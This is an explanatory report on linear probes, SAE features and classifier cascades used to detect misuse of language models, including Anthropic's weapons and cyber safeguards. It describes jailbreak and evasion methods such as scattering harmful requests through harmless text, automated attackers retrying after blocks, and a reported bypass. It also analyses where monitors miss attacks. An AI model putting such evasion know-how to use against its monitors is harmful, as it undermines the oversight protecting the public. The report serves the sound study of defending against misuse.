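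A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the start with the lowest validation error typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while a typical run of the best design beat a typical run of the mean linear probe by 3.9 points.

### Do probes beat language models?

In the paper's main table, the variant of the rolling-means probe that switches to MultiMax at inference has an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's text that this variant outperforms all the language models.

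The ranking depends on the weight given to misses. With the original weight of 1, the selected rolling-means probe has an error of 0.88%, lower than both Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%). The overall errors also don't match the weights as the paper describes them. Applying those weights to all nine rates in the table gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the rolling-means probe. Flash still has the lower error, so the recalculated figures don't support the claim in the text either. The best probes seem to come close to a language model's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute.

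The two kinds of detector also make different mistakes. The rolling-means probe flags fewer than half as many harmless security questions as Flash, while Flash misses about half as many disguised requests as the probe. They are therefore worth combining in a cascade, for which the researchers set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash judges the rest. The cascade had its lowest error, below that of either detector alone, when it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, though one passage in the appendix gives 3%. Sending more cases to Flash increased the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

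Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out part of Pro's cost. They warn that most of the error bars overlap, so the exact order of the combinations is uncertain. The best share of prompts to defer also depends on the mix of prompts, and their test data contain a much higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does.

### Intent or vocabulary?

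A request for help building a bomb usually contains the word "bomb". A probe could score well by reacting to such words, or to the way harmful requests are typically phrased, without representing anything like the user's intent. It would then flag harmless requests that use similar words or phrasing and miss harmful ones that don't.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes do this. They trained probes on the last layer of seven open models to distinguish one set of harmful prompts from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but caught 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts from two other benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench.

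A naive Bayes classifier did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data. It uses the frequency of words and short phrases to estimate whether a prompt is harmful, and its accuracy was 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has detected anything beyond wording.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of these altered prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts so they no longer followed the original pattern, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark with harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

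This is strong evidence against those particular probes but weaker evidence against probes in general, because the training data made the shortcut easy to learn. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections written in different styles, so a probe could use style to predict the label. For example, one of the two harmful training sets consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well in training and then label nearly everything in AdvBench harmless, which fits the catch rates of 0.4% to 15% for probes trained on the question set.

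The Gemini results also suggest that better probes respond to more than security vocabulary. The rolling-means probe flagged only 6.71% of the harmless security questions, which specialists chose for their similarity to attacks. A detector that relied on security terms alone would have flagged most of them.

### New models and old thresholds

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes rely on alarming words. He used all of XSTest, which pairs its 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones containing the same alarming words, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting those words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with "How can I kill a person?" He always tested a probe on types of prompts absent from its training data.

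He measured the AUC, the area under the whole curve of true positives against false positives. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on four models scored between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. This suggests that the probes used information that the words alone didn't provide.

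The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on a second benchmark, OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.64 and the four probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. They caught 59% to 81% of the prompts that OR-Bench labels toxic. The benchmark's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be labeling errors. Even so, the probes seem to respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

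Tsatsos's main experiment tests another shift that every company faces, the replacement of its model. He trained each probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. Further training changes a model's internal representations. To measure this change, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model's activations. This direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors.

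The probes' AUC changed little, by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. This is partly because a linear probe measures only how far an activation vector extends along the probe's weight vector *w*, so movement at right angles to *w* doesn't change the score. If rotation were the only cause of loss, a probe would keep a fraction of the separation between the classes equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% at 35 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos infers that some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

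But the AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, and a deployed monitor also needs a threshold. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those received lower scores. The default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful before the move to a distilled model, and 38% to 68% afterward. A company that updates its model may be able to keep the old probe, but it should set the threshold again using fresh examples from its own traffic.

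A misplaced threshold may also explain some of the failures that Wang and colleagues found. They reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a probe that caught 0% of HarmBench prompts may still have ranked them above most harmless ones. The published accuracies don't show how much of the drop came from bad ranking and how much from the threshold.

### A few real examples go a long way

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect a broader category than misuse, "high-stakes" exchanges in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These include requests for medical advice from people with no bad intentions. The team trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic examples from GPT-4o, after removing examples that were too easy for a simple word-based classifier. The test data included medical records, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful replies.

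The probes still performed well when moved from synthetic to realistic text, with an average AUC above 0.91, but this overstates how useful they would be as monitors. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest accepting a false positive rate of 20% to 40% from the probe and passing the flagged cases to a model that uses more compute. This catches many more of the serious cases, but the second model then has to read a large part of all traffic.

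The test may also have been easier than real traffic. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, and these agreed well with human labels in checks. However, the researchers discarded cases that it labeled ambiguous, and such cases are common in practice.

The probe still made some errors because of wording. It classified a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

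The most useful finding for a company is that a small amount of real data improves a probe. Adding 32 labeled examples from the target setting helped, and with more examples the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B used as a prompted classifier. The synthetic data was still valuable even with 256 real examples. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give their language-model classifiers the same extra training, so the comparison favors the probes. But retraining a probe takes so little compute that a company can repeat it whenever traffic changes.

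Their experiments also show that the best rule for combining token scores depends on what the probe is meant to detect. The maximum of rolling means was generally worse than a plain average for detecting high stakes, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. But a request for help with a cyberattack can fit in one sentence, which suits a probe that scores a conversation by its most suspicious window.

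### Users who adapt

The shifts described so far are mostly accidental, but a malicious user creates one on purpose, and some reported scores don't cover that case. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small neural network on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It reached F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, three safety benchmarks. But they trained and tested on separate parts of the same benchmarks, and they excluded the WildJailbreak prompts written to evade safeguards. The 99% therefore measures how well the network recognizes undisguised requests similar to those it was trained on.

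Khatri and colleagues argue that probes give the defender an advantage because an outside attacker cannot see the activations. But the attacker writes the prompt that produces them, and learns from a refusal that one version of the prompt failed.

In the Gemini results, only one detector missed fewer than 2% of the publicly known jailbreaks, and it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. The selected probe missed 42% of the disguised requests. Each of these requests was a single attempt written without feedback from the probe, so someone who kept trying might evade it more often.

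A user who tries repeatedly also gives the company more chances to notice the misuse. If each disguised request had an independent 42% chance of evading the probe, the chance of five in a row evading it would be only about 1.3%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user who finds a disguise that works can reuse it. But a company that records flags for each account can still catch people it would miss if it checked each prompt in isolation.

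## How are probes used in deployed safeguards?

Companies that run probes in their products use them mainly to decide which exchanges should get more expensive checks. The fullest public account of such a system is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes three successive redesigns of Anthropic's safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid people to attack each version. In 2026 it extended the design to cyberattacks and blocked far more requests, which made the drawbacks for ordinary users much more visible.

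### From separate filters to a cascade

The older safeguard used two external classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the model's reply, but neither checked the two together. Attackers exploited this by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or by having the model word its answer so that it only made sense alongside the prompt.

Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. These drops did little to reassure the researchers, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

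Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. To compare the designs, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in about 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. But the new design needed 50% more compute, since a larger model had to read every reply.

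To reduce the cost, they built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. A small one screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to one roughly three times as expensive. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total because it has to process everything. It is also the part that a probe can replace.

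### How the probe and the classifier share the decision

In the final version, a linear probe monitors every exchange using the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, which Anthropic made by retraining the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month of real traffic, about 5.5% of it went to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

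final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above zero. If the probe gives an exchange +3 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system refuses. The classifier's score would have to be below about −3.7 to prevent the refusal, so the classifier can outweigh the probe only when it is quite confident.

For the other 94.5% of traffic, the probe's decision is final, so the classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe misses.

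The published figures indicate that most of the compute savings over the cascade of two external classifiers come from no longer running the small one, and that the probe itself adds almost nothing. On a scale where the oldest system uses 100 units of compute, the cascade uses 27.8. Its larger classifier accounts for 23% of that, or 6.4, when it processes 10% of traffic. At 5.5% of traffic, it should use about 3.5, which is the figure reported for the entire final system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that system at roughly 1% additional compute when it guards Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

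The weighted loss described earlier has a temperature τ, which controls how strongly training concentrates on the most suspicious tokens. Each token's loss is weighted in proportion to e^(*z*ₜ/τ), where *z*ₜ is the window average. A very large τ gives all tokens nearly equal weight, while a τ close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used τ = 1. They also tried predicting the label from the highest score reached so far, which matches how the probe works in operation, but this did worse. They note that the probe can then learn only from the token with the maximum score. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also let more attacks through.

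The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier on the recorded attacks. Averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of two external classifiers, even though the second external classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. If two detectors have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has the variance

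σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, but 35% when it is 0.3. These two correlations are invented, but the researchers found that the probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the attacks were less similar than those of the two external classifiers. They chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights were already close to the best.

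Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The published tests don't establish this, because the attackers faced the complete system and their failures could be due to the probe, the external classifier or the model's own refusals. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that probes are easier to attack.

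### How well the cascade held up

The table compares the four systems. A lower number is better in every column.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
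| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in these tests means an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The reduction in compute is large and well supported, but the improvement in robustness is much less certain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, attackers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. (These figures treat attempts as independent, which they aren't.) The guarded models, rewards and some of the test questions also changed between rounds. The results support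 the more modest conclusion that the probe cut the cascade's compute about eightfold without making it noticeably easier to break.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

The refusal rates need a similar correction. Anthropic's announcement describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's reported 0.38%. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their own version of the original design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. By that comparison the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The 0.05% rate comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which a system scores real traffic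 without affecting users.

The average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. The probe flagged more harmless science requests than the external classifiers did, even though the researchers had set the probe and the classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary chatbot conversations. Biologists and chemists could therefore face more false alarms than the average suggests.

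### Why most refusals are mistakes

Suppose the final system handles a million exchanges. At the published rates, it sends 55,000 to the external classifier and refuses 500. Suppose also that 10 of the million are truly harmful and the system catches all of them. This number is an assumption, since nobody has published the real one. Then

correct refusals / all refusals = 10 / 500 = 2%

The other 490 refusals are mistakes, even though the system refuses only about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. The system already catches every attack in this example, so better detection cannot raise the share of correct refusals above 2%. For half of the refusals to be correct, the system could refuse only 10 harmless exchanges, or one in 100,000.

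This may be acceptable if a mistake only means that someone doesn't get an answer. But a single refusal is far too little evidence for closing an account or reporting someone to the police. If false alarms were spread at random, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges would have about a 39% chance of being refused at least once.

In practice, flags are concentrated in some accounts more than others. A virologist asks about viruses every day, so her account would collect flags much faster than most. This limits how much a company can learn from counting flags per account, because the count can reflect a person's profession as well as repeated attempts at misuse.

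### Probes for cyberattacks

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with six new probes to track different forms of cyber misuse, and said it might soon start blocking abuse in real time. The company warned that blocking would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic also used interpretability to examine the model itself for misalignment, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

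Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 two months later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes the launch as a trial of new safeguards on a less capable model before Anthropic releases its most capable "Mythos-class" models more widely.

That release followed on June 9, when Anthropic made one underlying model available in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to selected organizations that defend critical software, while Claude Fable 5 has additional safeguards and went to the general public.

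Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5's cyber safeguard as a cascade. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools on its own, because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

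The safeguard blocks much more than obvious attacks, including "dual-use" work such as finding flaws in software, which could help an attacker or a defender. In most Anthropic products, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused outright. False alarms are therefore less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer.

In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker tried to get models to complete short offensive tasks, and could split up the tasks and start again when blocked. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The safeguard also flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, but it took an average of 27 turns to do so. That can still be soon enough to stop a large operation, but it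 may be too late if the first steps are already useful to the attacker.

Outside testers had much more success with new attacks than with old ones. One partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and Fable 5 never complied. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed only a few hours to develop a new jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but they could not reliably get a complete one. They were still working when Anthropic released the model.

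In a public bounty program, people made about 100,000 attempts against nearly the same safeguard on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single, relatively simple task. But they had no programmatic access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so people need to watch for successful attacks and repair the safeguard quickly.

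### A narrow bypass and a worldwide suspension

Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) had argued that this was a narrow bypass and that other public models could do the same. In later tests, all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.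 Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only that material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and says the Amazon finding falls within it. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a bypass of the margin from the beginning of a more serious one.

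Anthropic has proposed that the industry score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, and how easy they are to use and to find. A jailbreak that only provided help available from any free model would get a low score for added ability, even if it worked every time.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Closing this narrow gap also meant flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) reported the return of Fable 5 the next day in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

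### Retuning the biology classifiers

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company wanted to make the model available for other work while it refined the classifiers. It believed the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. It had rewritten the rules that define allowed and blocked content, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional research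 in those fields.

Most of the original biology fallbacks were unnecessary under the new rules. But the 85% measures only how much less often the safeguard intervenes, and a classifier that had simply become more lenient would also intervene less. Judging the new classifier therefore also requires knowing the share of harmful and dual-use research that it misses. Anthropic doesn't give that share, but says the classifier still generally triggers on such research.

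Anthropic made a smaller change to the cyber safeguards in September. Its system card for Fable 5.1 says the safeguards are still meant to block the same risky exchanges, but Anthropic now allows the model to do some vulnerability discovery.

### What Google and OpenAI use

Like Anthropic, Google has run probes in public versions of its model. OpenAI has described a cascade with a different first stage. According to its GPT-5 system card, as quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast "topical classifier" first determines whether the content is related to biology, and a more compute-intensive monitor then examines the biology-related exchanges.

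OpenAI's topic filter reads text and needs no access to activations. Its task is also easier than that of Anthropic's probe, since it only has to recognize that a conversation is about biology, not distinguish a student from an attacker. But it sends all harmless biology questions to the second stage, which takes more compute. Anthropic's probe is meant to detect attempts to obtain harmful information at the first stage, so it passes on less text but is more likely to miss something.

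A company can therefore build a working cascade without interpretability, as Anthropic did in the version with two external classifiers. The clearest benefit of a probe is that it uses little compute. With or without a probe, a cascade depends on the company running the model itself, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the monitor out.

### The cost of blocking more

Fable 5's safeguards intervene far more often than the 0.05% reported for the weapons safeguard on Sonnet 4.5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* cites Anthropic's figure that under 5% of sessions involve a fallback. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards cover many more topics. At a 5% rate, a million sessions would produce 50,000 fallbacks. If 10 of those sessions were truly harmful,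 only one fallback in 5,000 would be correct.

The burden also depends on how a customer uses the model. In the chat application, fallback is automatic and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get an error message by default and must set up the fallback themselves. Forrester, a research company that advises businesses, points out that these customers depend on a safeguard they don't operate. Customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which Anthropic says is necessary to study and stop jailbreaks.

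Another risk is that companies will use the same tools for purposes that have little to do with weapons. A company can train a classifier to recognize almost anything it has examples of. According to the system card, which Anthropic (2026) revised two days after the release, Fable 5 also has classifiers for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model and for work on developing advanced AI systems, such as building training pipelines or designing specialized chips.

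Anthropic's stated reason is that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who build similarly dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it acknowledges that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The company also has an obvious commercial interest, since its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive contributed to the decision.

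At first, Anthropic hid this safeguard, so users could not tell when it had affected an answer. The company reversed that decision within days, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it must withstand users testing it for weaknesses. A hidden one, it said, could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity.

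The explanation is plausible, but hiding the safeguard also made its mistakes harder to detect. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had intervened, and so had no reason to complain about a false alarm. Anthropic would therefore have learned less about the safeguard's error rate. A visible fallback solves that problem but leaves open whether the category should exist. Willison would prefer that Anthropic drop the category.

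## Does misuse detection need mechanistic understanding?

Anthropic and Google built probes for harmful requests from labeled examples and model activations, without working out how their models recognize such requests. A detector made of parts that people understand might still work better, because it could rely on the relevant concepts and ignore coincidences in the training data. Researchers have tested this idea mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For kinds of harm that developers can already label, plain probes have usually matched or beaten SAE features, which have been more useful for finding mistakes in the training data.

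### How a sparse autoencoder becomes a detector

Training an SAE requires no labels. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and store its activation vectors *a* from one layer. They then train a small network to rebuild each vector from a much longer list of feature strengths *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of *W*₂ are the dictionary directions, and *â* is the reconstruction. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual loss:

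loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between *a* and *â*. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

Suppose the dictionary directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that *a* extends a distance *c* along one of them. Giving that feature a strength of *f* adds (*c* − *f*)² + λ*f* to the loss. This sum is lowest at *f* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if *c* is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a component of 3 gets a strength of 2.5, while a component of 0.4 gets a strength of zero. The penalty therefore produces short lists of features, but it weakens strong signals and discards faint ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues,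 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that some newer designs avoid the weakening, for example by keeping a fixed number of features for each input. But training still optimizes only for reconstruction and sparsity, so the SAE may discard a faint signal even if it separates a disguised weapons request from a chemistry question.

To make a detector, researchers run labeled prompts through the model and the SAE. For each feature they record its strength at the last token, or its highest strength anywhere in the prompt. They select the *k* features whose average strength differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, and fit a logistic regression to those:

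score = *b* + *w*₁*f*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

With *k* = 16, a person can read a description of every feature in the detector. A language model usually writes each description after seeing texts that activate the feature.

Running an SAE takes far more compute than running a linear probe. For a model of width 4,096, computing the strengths of all the features in a 16,384-feature dictionary takes about 134 million operations per token, compared with about 8,000 for a linear probe on the same layer. A finished detector can avoid most of this computation by computing only the features it uses.

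### Comparisons with plain probes

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic on prompts about biological weapons. The researchers trained one classifier on SAE features and another on raw activations, both with synthetic prompts, and tested them on several other sets of prompts. On synthetic prompts, the feature classifier did about as well as the activation classifier or slightly better, as long as it used each feature's highest strength in the prompt. On human prompts to Claude 3 Sonnet, the activation classifier did slightly better.

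The advantage of features was clearest on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, where the feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This seemed to show that features capture what a prompt is about, regardless of its language or encoding.

However, the comparison put the raw activations at a disadvantage. Bricken and colleagues took each neuron's highest value across the prompt, as they did for each feature. This makes sense for a feature, because a high value anywhere suggests that the concept came up. But a single neuron rarely represents one concept, so taking each neuron's maximum combines unrelated values from different tokens.

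Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. When both methods read only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the highest feature strengths from the whole prompt while the baselines still read one token. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers added to the baselines an attention probe, which learns how to weigh the tokens. The exact shares mean little, because they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, while the paper mentions 60. But a large part of the apparent benefit came from reading more tokens rather than from using features.

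Their main experiment covered 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods changed the choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They also tested conditions in which they expected SAE features to help: as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and up to half the labels wrong. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of them.

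Features also carried over to new kinds of text less well than the Anthropic result suggested. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English prompts but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Performance on translated text therefore seems to depend on the concept and the dictionary, and readable features aren't necessarily more abstract than raw activations.

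Most of these datasets are unrelated to misuse. In the most relevant test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained detectors for harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B. They used about 4,000 training prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench, some disguised with jailbreaks, and harmless ones from Alpaca. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. A separate set of 3,850 prompts used sources, jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that the detectors had not seen in training.

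The plain linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this new set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data properly. About 20 features together could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected a detector with a few features to do better than the probe on the new set, since it would have less opportunity to learn coincidences.

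Another experiment suggests why. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The SAE seems to have lost information that mattered much more for new prompts than for familiar ones.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best have tied with it, and the test could not reveal an advantage on harder cases. The disguised cyberattack requests that Google's probes for Gemini often missed would have been a more demanding test. The results are still strong evidence against the original hope, because the features did worse where the researchers had expected them to help. The DeepMind team cited its own results and similar ones elsewhere when it reduced its work on SAEs. It isn't clear whether better SAEs would solve the problem. The team suggests that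 "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and people who label prompts may also draw the boundary differently.

### Where SAE features have an advantage

Newer comparisons have not reversed this result for known kinds of misuse. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tested detectors for requests that would make an AI agent reveal private information. The best SAE probe was 99.58% accurate, but linear probes did about as well and don't require training an SAE.

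A clear exception comes from work on reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that SAE features detected manipulated inputs to a deliberately poisoned reward model far better than a linear probe on raw activations did. Changing the classifier or compressing the activations in another way did not close the gap. However, this task is quite different from judging users' requests.

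SAEs may also help when a company has no examples of the harm it wants to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) uses only safe prompts for training. Its method groups these prompts by their SAE features, keeps the features that are active most often, and flags any new prompt that lies far from the nearest group. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, it had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. A supervised linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.99, so labels still help when they are available.

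Even without labels, the benefit of SAEs was modest. An older statistical method, which measures how far a prompt lies from the usual range, came within 0.025 of the better of Chen and colleagues' two SAE methods on four of the five larger models. A detector of unusual prompts could also flag a specialist's rare but legitimate questions. And the SAE methods work without anyone interpreting the features, so their success doesn't show that understanding the features improves detection.

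*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) reconciles the mixed results by arguing that SAEs are suited to discovering concepts nobody has specified, while other methods are better for acting on known ones. This fits the evidence on misuse fairly well, since a developer who wants to detect requests for nerve agents already knows which concept to look for.

There are practical exceptions. Oldfield and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Goodfire about SAE probes that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, used in production to detect personal information. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so its report is not an independent comparison.

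### Finding bad cues in training data

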